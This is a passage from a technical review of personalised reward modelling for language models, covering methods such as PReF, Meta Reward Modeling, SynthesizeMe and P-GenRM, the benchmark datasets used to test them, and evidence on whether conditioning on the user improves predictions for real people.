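As in the vaccine example, some comparisons reveal much more about a user than others. Poddar and colleagues had VPL choose the set of questions whose answers should most reduce its uncertainty about z. In their simulated control tasks, questions chosen this way worked as well as twice as many random ones.

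Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply the idea to language models. In their method, PReF, each user's reward is a weighted sum of base rewards learned from many users, as in the reward-feature model. To learn the base rewards, the researchers arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They find the main patterns in the table with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and start training from those patterns. Results varied much more between runs when training started from random values.

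With the base rewards fixed, PReF estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression after each answer, and then picks the next question. Write d for the difference between the two responses' base rewards, a list with one number per base reward. For each past question s, let p_s be the model's current probability that the user prefers the first response. PReF computes the matrix

H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + cI,

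where c is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. H records how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and PReF looks for the pair that makes this largest.

For example, suppose there are two base rewards and c = 0.1. The user has answered four questions, all with d = (1, 0) and a predicted probability of 0.72. Each answer adds about 0.2 to the first diagonal entry of H, so the diagonal entries are about 0.9 and 0.1. Another question with d = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1.05, while one with d = (0, 1) has 3.16. PReF would therefore ask about two responses that differ only on the second base reward. The factor p(1 − p) also gives less weight to questions with predictable answers, since it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

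PReF can generate a pair of responses for the user to compare instead of searching for a suitable pair among existing ones. The base rewards of one response lie in the most uncertain direction, and those of the other lie in the opposite direction. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Most of the tests used language models as simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as liking long or short answers. They gave each simulated user two traits from different attributes, for 84 possible users. They compared PReF with VPL and PAL by how often a judge preferred each method's personalised response to the original model's.

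| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF after five answers, but it stops improving after ten. This may be because VPL's encoder compresses longer lists of answers poorly, while PReF's regression can use each extra answer directly. The users here also suit PReF, because a weighted sum can easily represent their two traits.

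A study with 28 volunteers is more convincing. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts, and PReF estimated their weights from the first 15 answers. In the other 15 comparisons, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The base rewards came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they were useful for real people. But the evaluation didn't include responses adapted to somebody else's weights, so some of the preference for the adapted versions could come from changes most people would like, such as better formatting.

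Several people must judge the same pairs, which is a practical obstacle. PRISM's participants mostly talked about different things, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add about 50 simulated judgments per prompt before they could use the dataset.

### Learning where to start

Weights fitted to only a few answers depend heavily on their starting values. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns those starting values. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum of shared base rewards, but every user's weights start from the same learned values, w₀.

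Training has two loops. The inner loop imitates the arrival of a new user: it takes a tenth of one training user's comparisons and moves the weights one step towards explaining them,

w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀),

where L is the Bradley-Terry loss on those comparisons, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. Suppose w₀ is (0.5, 0.5), and the user chooses a response that scores one point higher than its rival on the first base reward and one point lower on the second. The model gave this choice a probability of 50%. With α = 0.4, the step changes the weights to (0.7, 0.3).

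The outer loop then computes the loss of w_u on the user's remaining comparisons and adjusts w₀ and the base rewards to reduce it. A good w₀ is therefore one from which a single step helps most users, even if w₀ itself isn't the best set of weights for a user who has given no answers. For a new user, the method runs the same inner loop on their comparisons.

The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L_u by σ((L_u − τ)/0.5), where τ is roughly the median loss in the batch. If τ is 0.7, a loss of 1.0 gets a multiplier of 0.65 and a loss of 0.4 gets 0.35. Counting only the users with the highest losses worked less well because it made training unstable.

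Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on real annotators' choices. On PRISM, it predicted 65.2% of unseen users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a shared model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 training pairs per seen user, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. Part of this gain comes from better embeddings. With the older embeddings that most of the competing methods used, it scored 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on the Reddit summaries, which reduces its lead on PRISM to 0.7 points. It still did better than VPL, PAL and LoRe, none of which beat the shared model on PRISM.

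It is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from personalisation. Cai and colleagues used two base rewards and found that using one was only slightly worse. But with one base reward, a user's weight can only scale the scores or, if negative, reverse their order. A single small step is unlikely to make the weight negative, so nearly all users would get the same ranking of responses. Most of the accuracy must then come from a well-trained shared reward. However, accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, which suggests adapting the weights helps somewhat.

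The extra attention to difficult users had a small effect. For the worst-predicted tenth of unseen PRISM users, average accuracy was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are below chance, but bad luck could explain this without these users having unusual tastes, because the average user had only about three conversations in the test set. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

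### Choices without names

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, which makes it difficult to train even one good policy for everybody. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can use anonymous choices to determine which response has the higher average reward across user types.

Anonymous choices can look exactly the same in two populations that have different best single answers. In one, everybody picks y over y′ 55% of the time, so y's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the other, 60% of people pick y with probability 0.9 and 40% pick it with probability 0.025, so the overall rate is again 55%. But y's reward is higher by 2.20 for the larger group and lower by 3.66 for the smaller one, which gives an average difference of −0.15. The best single answer is therefore y in the first population and y′ in the second.

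Knowing that two choices came from the same person helps, even if the dataset doesn't identify that person. In a population split 51 to 49 between people with firm opposite tastes, one person's two answers to the same question always match. If everyone is nearly indifferent, the two answers match about half the time. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such linked choices to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, and use the estimate to correct the DPO loss. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

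The correction is only approximate. An exact loss exists if one person of every type labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose two types prefer y to y′ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Both pick y 18% of the time and both pick y′ 8% of the time. The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which is exactly the sum of the two types' reward differences, 2.20 and −1.39. Unanimous choices are therefore enough to estimate the average reward difference, but the loss discards the other 74% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer has to discard every disagreement. Their alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data. A developer who wants a single policy may therefore still need to train personalised reward models first.

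A developer could also learn reward directions from anonymous data, then use each new user's own answers to set that user's weights. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated driving and robot control, not for text. People compare trajectories, which are recordings of what the car or robot did. An encoder turns each trajectory into an embedding, and the researchers subtract the rejected trajectory's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The researchers keep both each direction w and its opposite −w, since different users may want opposite things.

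A new user's answers determine the weights. Each direction gets a score equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the user's choices, and rescaling the scores to add up to 1 gives the weights. If w gives every choice a probability of 0.8, then −w gives each one 0.2. If these are the only two directions, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the user's total direction is 0.6w. This method works with any number of answers, whereas VPL's encoder, as Kalra and colleagues implemented it, needs a fixed number.

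| Simulated task | Shared reward model | VPL | Anonymous choices | Choices with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen with four possible tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

These are accuracies on held-out choices, and each simulated user cares about a single objective, such as opening the microwave. VPL's poor results are partly due to posterior collapse, which Kalra and colleagues also observed in the larger and longer tasks. Accurate predictions didn't always lead to good behaviour. In the four-task kitchen, robots trained on rewards learned from anonymous choices completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time, compared with 66% when the training data included users' identities.

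The anonymous choices affect the directions less than the method's name suggests. Swapping the chosen and rejected trajectories changes their difference from d to −d, but PCA uses products of the entries of d, which stay the same. The choices can affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. The anonymous version's encoder doesn't use the choices either. The directions therefore mainly reflect how the trajectories differ rather than what people like about them.

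That can be enough when the trajectories differ mostly in what users care about, such as which goal the robot arm reaches. But two responses to one prompt may differ mostly in things hardly anyone cares about, such as which example they use, and PCA would rank those differences first. Decomposed Reward Models, an earlier method for text, may reduce this problem by using embeddings from language models already trained as reward models.

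## Conditioning on a written profile or context

A user vector usually stays the same whatever the person is doing. A developer can instead describe the user or the situation in words and put the description in the reward model's prompt. The reward is still r(x, y, u), but u is now text.

### Separating the situation from the choice

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that annotators sometimes agree on only about 65% of comparisons. One reason is that prompts can leave out relevant information. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and if the prompt doesn't include this, annotators have to guess.

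They therefore split a preference into two questions: which context applies, and which response is better in that context. A context z can be a short criterion, a description of the situation or a user profile. When several contexts are possible, the reward is an average over them:

r(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) r(x, z, y).

A model can make mistakes on either question. Let Δ_c be the true difference in reward between two responses in the true context c. Let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate when it knows c, and Δ̂_ĉ its estimate when it relies on a guessed context ĉ. Then

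|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

Suppose a doctor prefers a technical answer by 2 points. A model told that the reader is a doctor estimates 1.5, but one that wrongly infers that the reader is a patient estimates −1. The second model's error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the responses and 2.5 from inferring the wrong context.

A more specific context makes it easier to judge which response is preferred, but the context itself is harder to guess. In the extreme case, where the context is "the preferred response is y", judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the right response.

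### Data in which the preference reverses

To test whether models use context at all, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two responses to each prompt, along with two contexts that each favour a different response. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the pizza business. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student entering a business competition should prefer the second. Each pair of responses appears once with each context, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%.

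The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each context comes in two versions, a one-sentence criterion and a scenario that implies it. In a check of 100 samples of each, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

| Model | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% |
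| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The trained model had an advantage because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its training data in the same way as the test data. Training also raised accuracy on a separate dataset of system prompts and responses, from 67.9% to 78.7%, so part of the improvement carried over.

Some models barely used the context. Pitis and colleagues told models to rate poor responses higher, which should have made them disagree with a dataset's original labels. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of the labels, while the trained reward model agreed with 29.3%.

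They also tested the model on real choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the user picked. Because that context reveals the answer, the 90.9% result shows only that the model can follow a suitable context when given one.

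A user profile has to serve as context for many prompts, and it was less informative than a scenario. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs according to five invented profiles, and the trained model matched 80.3% of the labels when it saw the profile and 52.8% when it didn't. When GPT-4 Turbo instead inferred the profiles from example choices, the model matched 63.7% of the labels with two examples and 76.2% with 32.

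### One person in different situations

The same person can want opposite things in different contexts. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is having an emergency herself. If a system pools her choices from both situations, she will appear indifferent between the two styles, just as a divided population does.

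Learned features that depend on the prompt, like those in PAL-B, can help when the prompt reveals the situation. But if Alice types the same prompt in two different situations, a model with a constant user vector must rank the responses the same way both times unless it also receives the situation as an input.

It is hard to say how much people's preferences vary in this way. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected three posts per person from 1,667 Reddit users, with each person's posts coming from different forums, and used a language model to estimate 26 psychological traits from each post. Differences between people accounted for 26% to 28% of the variance. The rest includes both real changes within a person and measurement error. The error may be large, because two ways of measuring the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06.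 The study also measured traits in Reddit posts rather than preferences between chatbot responses.

A model given text about the user may still not notice when the situation matters. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a stored preference and two situations, only one of which called for using it. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when shown four possible replies, but told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop when it wrote its own answer.

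Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of pairs of written answers used the preference in both situations, and only 4% to 18% were right in both. Language models wrote the 1,227 test cases and judged the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real conversations.

### Writing a persona from past choices

Most users don't arrive with a profile. A developer could put their whole history in the prompt, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that raw profiles made reward models perform worse. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turn the history into a shorter text. Their method typically starts from 5 to 15 preference pairs and has three steps:

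1. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each pair and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
2. A language model turns the explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system searches for the user's most informative past choices and adds them as examples.

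A language model then uses the persona and examples to judge new pairs. To test this, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of real people, 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. The selection favours personalisation because they kept only users with at least five pairs, prompts that a language model classified as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly.

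| What the judge reads about the user | Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B | Chatbot Arena, Llama 70B | PRISM, Llama 8B | PRISM, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. With the larger model, neither using the persona alone nor adding it to the examples helped. The smaller model did better, reaching 61.6% and 55.2%, when the instructions for writing personas had been optimised with the larger model.

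A shared reward model trained on many users' choices beat all of these judges, reaching 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM at the larger size. Adding personas to it changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

### Writing new criteria for each request

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user and uses it for every prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba developed P-GenRM, which writes a new persona for each request. Its inputs are the request, the candidate responses, three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It first writes a persona for the situation, then a list of weighted criteria, and finally a score for each response.

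For one user who asked for music recommendations, the criteria gave 30 points out of 100 to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, accuracy and nuance got 25 points, philosophical engagement got 15, and creativity was not included. The explanations don't always match the criteria. In the second case, the explanation lists the user's weight on values as 30 for ethical topics, but the criteria give values only 5.

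Training has three stages. OpenAI's o3 first writes example evaluations, and a Llama model learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter. In the second stage, the model has to infer preferences from past choices alone, and reinforcement learning rewards it with

R = 0.5 · PR + OR.

OR is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. PR is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers what the user said they wanted. If the user stated no preferences, a language model supplies likely ones. The third stage adds more difficult pairs and drops PR.

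P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users. The system groups the written preference analyses into 50 clusters, finds the new user's nearest cluster, and picks the most similar users in it. It scores each response several times using the user's own choices and several times using the similar users' choices, then adds the two averages. These are the results on PersonalRewardBench for the 8-billion-parameter model:

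| Evaluations of each response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own choices | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's own choices | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user's own choices | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

A shared reward model scored 67.2% and 63.3% in the same experiments. Most of the gain from extra evaluations is available without similar users. Using 8 similar users beat using 32 evaluations of the user's own choices by less than half a point, although it needed fewer evaluations. Using 16 similar users removed the benefit.

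Zhang and colleagues also compared their approach with a fixed SynthesizeMe persona, using o3 as the judge for both. Accuracy on PRISM was 63.9% with new criteria for each request and 58.5% with the fixed persona. But their prompt also has fields for the user's stated wishes and attribute ratings, which SynthesizeMe doesn't use, so the extra information may explain part of the gap.

The evidence on new users is weaker. In a test on questions from online forums, P-GenRM ranked six language models by the quality of their answers. Its three rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for a much larger Qwen model. With only six models to rank, swapping two neighbours in one of the three rankings would account for that gap. Other language models supplied the reference rankings, so no user judged the answers.

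### Profiles at large scale

Few real people have long histories, so Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) constructed users in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*. Their dataset, AlignX, has 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. It describes preferences on 90 dimensions, including personality traits, psychological needs, qualities such as honesty, and interests such as camping. A user's preference on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral.

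A language model first rates every reply to a post on the dimensions. The researchers then pick two replies that differ and mark one as preferred. They build a history for this imaginary user from replies and pairs with similar ratings on other posts, and these may come from many different people. A language model then compares the two original replies and describes someone who would prefer the marked one.

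This last step can invent traits. The instructions include a worked example in which the preferred reply defends people trying to get a decent job and perhaps move out of their parents' house. The resulting persona is a man who founded a tech startup. The reply doesn't mention a startup or the writer's gender, yet the instructions present this persona to the language model as a good example.

Li, Guan and colleagues trained one language model to take the profile directly as input and another to take a list of directions extracted from it, such as "Low Agreeableness". After training on all the data, the first model favoured the designated reply in 91.4% of AlignX tests when given the written description, but in only 58.5% when given four past choices. The description comes from the same pair of replies that the model judges, so the higher figure is weak evidence that it can predict a new choice.

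This model scored 68.2% on real PRISM choices, compared with 66.9% for a Mistral model with no training on AlignX. A model trained on only 7% of the data scored 76.7%, which suggests that the model trained on the full dataset learned patterns that don't apply to real users.

### Asking the user

A system with no history of a user can ask the user questions. PrefDisco tests this on ten existing benchmarks, from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Each simulated user cares about a few attributes of an explanation and has a preferred value and a weight for each. A language model may use up to five turns, and the simulated user answers its questions without volunteering anything else. A grader then gives the final response a score of up to 5 on each attribute and averages the scores using the user's weights.

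Li, Bose and colleagues compared these scores with those of a response written without any user information. They tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), asking questions made the response fit the user worse. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

When the researchers forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more helped on social reasoning but hurt on mathematics and science. Personalisation also reduced accuracy. The models answered 65.2% of problems correctly with no user information, 61.8% when they received the full profile at the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask.

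The simulated users may not want what real users would, because language models wrote the profiles and decided which attributes mattered. In a check of 20 scenarios, those decisions matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Whether users can rely on a written profile

A user can read a written profile and delete a false statement, which is impossible with a user vector. The profile also works without retraining the model for each user, and a profile written with one model sometimes works with another. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts written with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still helped GPT-4o-mini. But their accuracy figures, like those of Zhang and colleagues, come from profiles that users hadn't corrected, so the figures don't show how much corrections would help.

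In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 different information about a sample of PRISM users. It predicted 62.4% of choices with no user information, 64.2% with the user's own account of how an AI should behave, and 64.0% with an inferred persona. With both, plus the user's attribute ratings, it predicted 66.2%. These results suggest that what users say is useful, but that their past choices reveal some things they don't write down.

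Turning a person's choices into a written profile also loses information. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in a person's examples.

Personas can also be too general. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare these statements with the personas. With the largest model, 56% of personas were a strong match for the right user, but 46% to 47% also matched a randomly chosen user, so many of them evidently describe what nearly everyone wants.

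There is less evidence on stereotypes. Demographic details such as age and religion raised o3's accuracy in the PRISM sample by less than a percentage point, so a profile writer has little reason to infer tastes from them. Li, Guan and colleagues checked AlignX for a link between gender and a need to be looked after, and found similar numbers of examples for all four combinations. They examined only that pair closely, though nearly all pairs of dimensions had correlations below 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 could still reflect a substantial stereotype.

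Harry and colleagues found that reward models scored identical responses differently depending on the user's profile, and that the favoured users differed from model to model. This is worrying if training compares rewards across users. But if a profile shifts every response's score by the same amount, the shift doesn't change which response that user gets.

A profile can affect judgments even when it belongs to the wrong person. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it had not seen the user's profile, and in 54.8% when it had. Scrambling the profiles among users removed only 57% of that shift. Expressive users preferred the personalised response 62.8% of the time, but silent users only 39.5%, perhaps because silent users reveal less information for a profile.

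## Whether conditioning on the user improves predictions

Personalised reward models often beat a shared one by a wide margin on simulated users, but by only a few points, or not at all, on real people. This is partly because of how researchers build the test data.

### Five test datasets

Most tests use one of five datasets, all of which record which user made each choice.

| Dataset | Who chooses | What they compare |
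|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with assigned tastes | Responses written to suit opposite tastes |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users built from reward models | Responses from eight strong language models |
| Reddit TL;DR | A small group of paid annotators | Two summaries of a Reddit post |
| PRISM | About 1,500 people in 75 countries | Responses from 21 language models, often on questions about values |
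| Community Alignment | About 15,000 people in five countries | Responses to prompts in several languages |

P-SOUPS gives each simulated user one of two opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so its users disagree by design.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulates users with ten existing reward models. Each user is a list of ten weights, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores. A setting called α controls how much the users differ. When α is very small, each user's reward comes almost entirely from one reward model. When it is larger, the weights are more even and the users agree more often. The responses all come from capable models, so quality alone seldom decides the winner. One response gets a majority of the simulated users' votes on about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when users are simulated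 by giving a model written personas.

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition test that includes telling 120 dog breeds apart. Few people need a program to do that, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on practical tasks. The comparison is fair for testing whether a method can learn different tastes, but it doesn't help estimate how much real tastes differ.

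### The room for personalisation

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again. This limits how much personalisation can improve on a shared model, since the room for improvement is the gap between that model's accuracy and the user's own consistency.

A simple model shows what determines its size. Suppose a user has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability q. A shared model predicts the wrong favourite for this user on a share d of the pairs. Its accuracy is (1 − d)q + d(1 − q), while a perfect personal model scores q. The difference is

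possible gain = d(2q − 1).

If d is 0.15, personalisation can add 15 points when the user is perfectly consistent, 9 points when the user picks the favourite only 80% of the time, and nothing when the user picks at random.

Dong and colleagues had no repeated choices from real people, so they could only guess at this consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it with ten people, who judged the same 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

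With 68% agreement, the best accuracy a model could reach is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if people pick their more likely answer with the same probability q on every pair, because two answers then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. It is 68% if people are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The ceiling for these ten people probably lies between those extremes, but the sample is tiny, and the agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 11 points. Switching to "about the same" also seems to count as a changed answer, which would make both ceilings too low.

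A poor shared model can also make the room for personalisation look large. On Reddit TL;DR, always following the majority would predict at least 81% of each annotator's choices, but the shared model that Dong and colleagues trained predicted only 64%. At least 17 percentage points of its error therefore come from failing to predict what most annotators prefer. A better shared model could remove that part of the error without using information about individual annotators.

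### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting choices, most of them built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

- Two models ignore the user. One is an existing reward model used unchanged, and the other is a shared model trained on everyone's choices.
- Retrieval puts three of the user's past choices on similar prompts into a language model's prompt.
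- The user-ID model reads an ID along with the prompt.
- Individual models are separate reward models, one per user.
- VPL infers a user vector from past choices with an encoder.
- Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network across many users to predict a person's choices from the embeddings of a few examples.
- The personalised reward model learns a vector for each user. Its training loss mixes predictions made with that vector and predictions made with a generic one, so it also learns what users have in common.

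These are the accuracies with the largest training sets, along with two measures of disagreement.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Retrieval | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| User-ID model | 50% | 72% | 61% |
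| Individual models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Personalised reward model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues found that methods differ by up to 36 points, which matches the gap on P-SOUPS between the personalised reward model and the user-ID model. Both models receive the user's identity, so identifying the user is not enough, and the model also has to learn how to use the identity.

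On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with real people, the personalised reward model beat the shared model by 4 points. It beat the existing reward model, which was not trained on the annotators' choices, by 3. With only 1,000 training pairs, the personalised model scored 57% and the shared model 59%. The five annotators are the most prolific in the dataset, so they supply far more data than an ordinary user would.

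The researchers tested predictions for new users only on PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated. With 30 choices from a new user, GPO reached 83%, compared with 74% for the shared model. With 100 choices it reached 85%, as good as an individual model trained on the user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% with 30 choices, and training the shared model further on the new user's choices gave 71%. GPO's success may depend on the users being simulated, since it trailed the shared model by 5 points on the real annotators in TL;DR.

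One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than chance. An individual model reached 71% and GPO 81%, but the personalised reward model reached only 57%, despite having the best average accuracy. GPO scored below 50% for two of the other users. VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight users, which could mean that its encoder had collapsed or that the table contains an error.

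Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench and trained it further on each dataset. The losses were largest on P-SOUPS:

| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
| Shared model | 70% | 58% |
| User-ID model | 70% | 54% |
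| Individual models | 82% | 77% |

The shared model lost more than the individual models did on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and P-SOUPS. These losses seem to come from further training on the datasets rather than from personalisation. On P-SOUPS, a shared model has to fit contradictory labels, which may overwrite more of what it had learned earlier.

### Removing the personal part of a model

When a personalised model beats a shared one, the reason may be that its shared part is better. Eldagla and colleagues built a model, Reward Basis Decomposition, that can separate the two explanations. Like LoRe, it scores responses on reward directions that all users share, but it learns its own directions and splits each user's weights into a population part w̄ and a personal part δ_u:

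r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

Suppose response y scores 2 and 0 on two directions and y′ scores 0.5 and 2. With population weights of 0.6 and 0.4, y totals 1.2 and y′ totals 1.1, so the model predicts that y is preferred. If a user's personal part adds −0.3 and 0.1 to those weights, they become 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are then 0.6 for y and 1.15 for y′, so the model predicts y′ for this user. Setting the personal part to zero switches the prediction back to y. If the personal parts have captured real differences between users, removing them all should lower held-out accuracy.

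Training maximises the likelihood of the choices, with separate penalties on the sizes of the population reward and the personal deviations. Unlike LoRe, the model allows negative weights. Its inputs are embeddings from Skywork, a frozen reward model, and the baseline is Skywork's own score.

For Community Alignment, the researchers sampled 200 people from the English-language data, each with at least 50 usable pairs. The median was 225 pairs, far more than most new users would supply. Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The new model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than Skywork, and LoRe was about 3 points less accurate. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training choices.

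Removing the personal parts changed the new model's accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The whole 3-point gain came from a better description of what users have in common. A conventional comparison would have shown that the personalised model beat both the original reward model and LoRe, and a reader could easily have attributed the gain to personalisation.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method had hidden a real effect. Removing the penalty on personal deviations made no difference, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. They also trained on 140 people and fitted only the personal deviations for the other 60. With five choices from each new person, the adapted model scored 65.4%, compared with 66.6% using the population weights for everyone. With 50 choices, it scored 66.1%, still below the population weights,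 because the adaptation was fitting noise.

PRISM gave the same result with 1,029 people. The population part raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a person's own reward direction predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random.

### What the planted preferences rule out

A model can fail to find personal preferences because they aren't in the data or because the method can't detect them. To check the method, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users with known tastes over ten concepts. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction for all users scored 52% on held-out choices, while each user's own direction scored 91%. A user's own direction beat another user's by an average of 40 points across four runs.

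They also planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings. They picked one direction, removed the existing preference along it, and divided people into two groups with opposite preferences along that direction. Then they shifted the differences between responses to match. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it.

These controls rule out several explanations for why conditioning on the user did not improve predictions. The method can represent opposite tastes, the software can find them, and 15 pairs per person is enough when the signal is strong.

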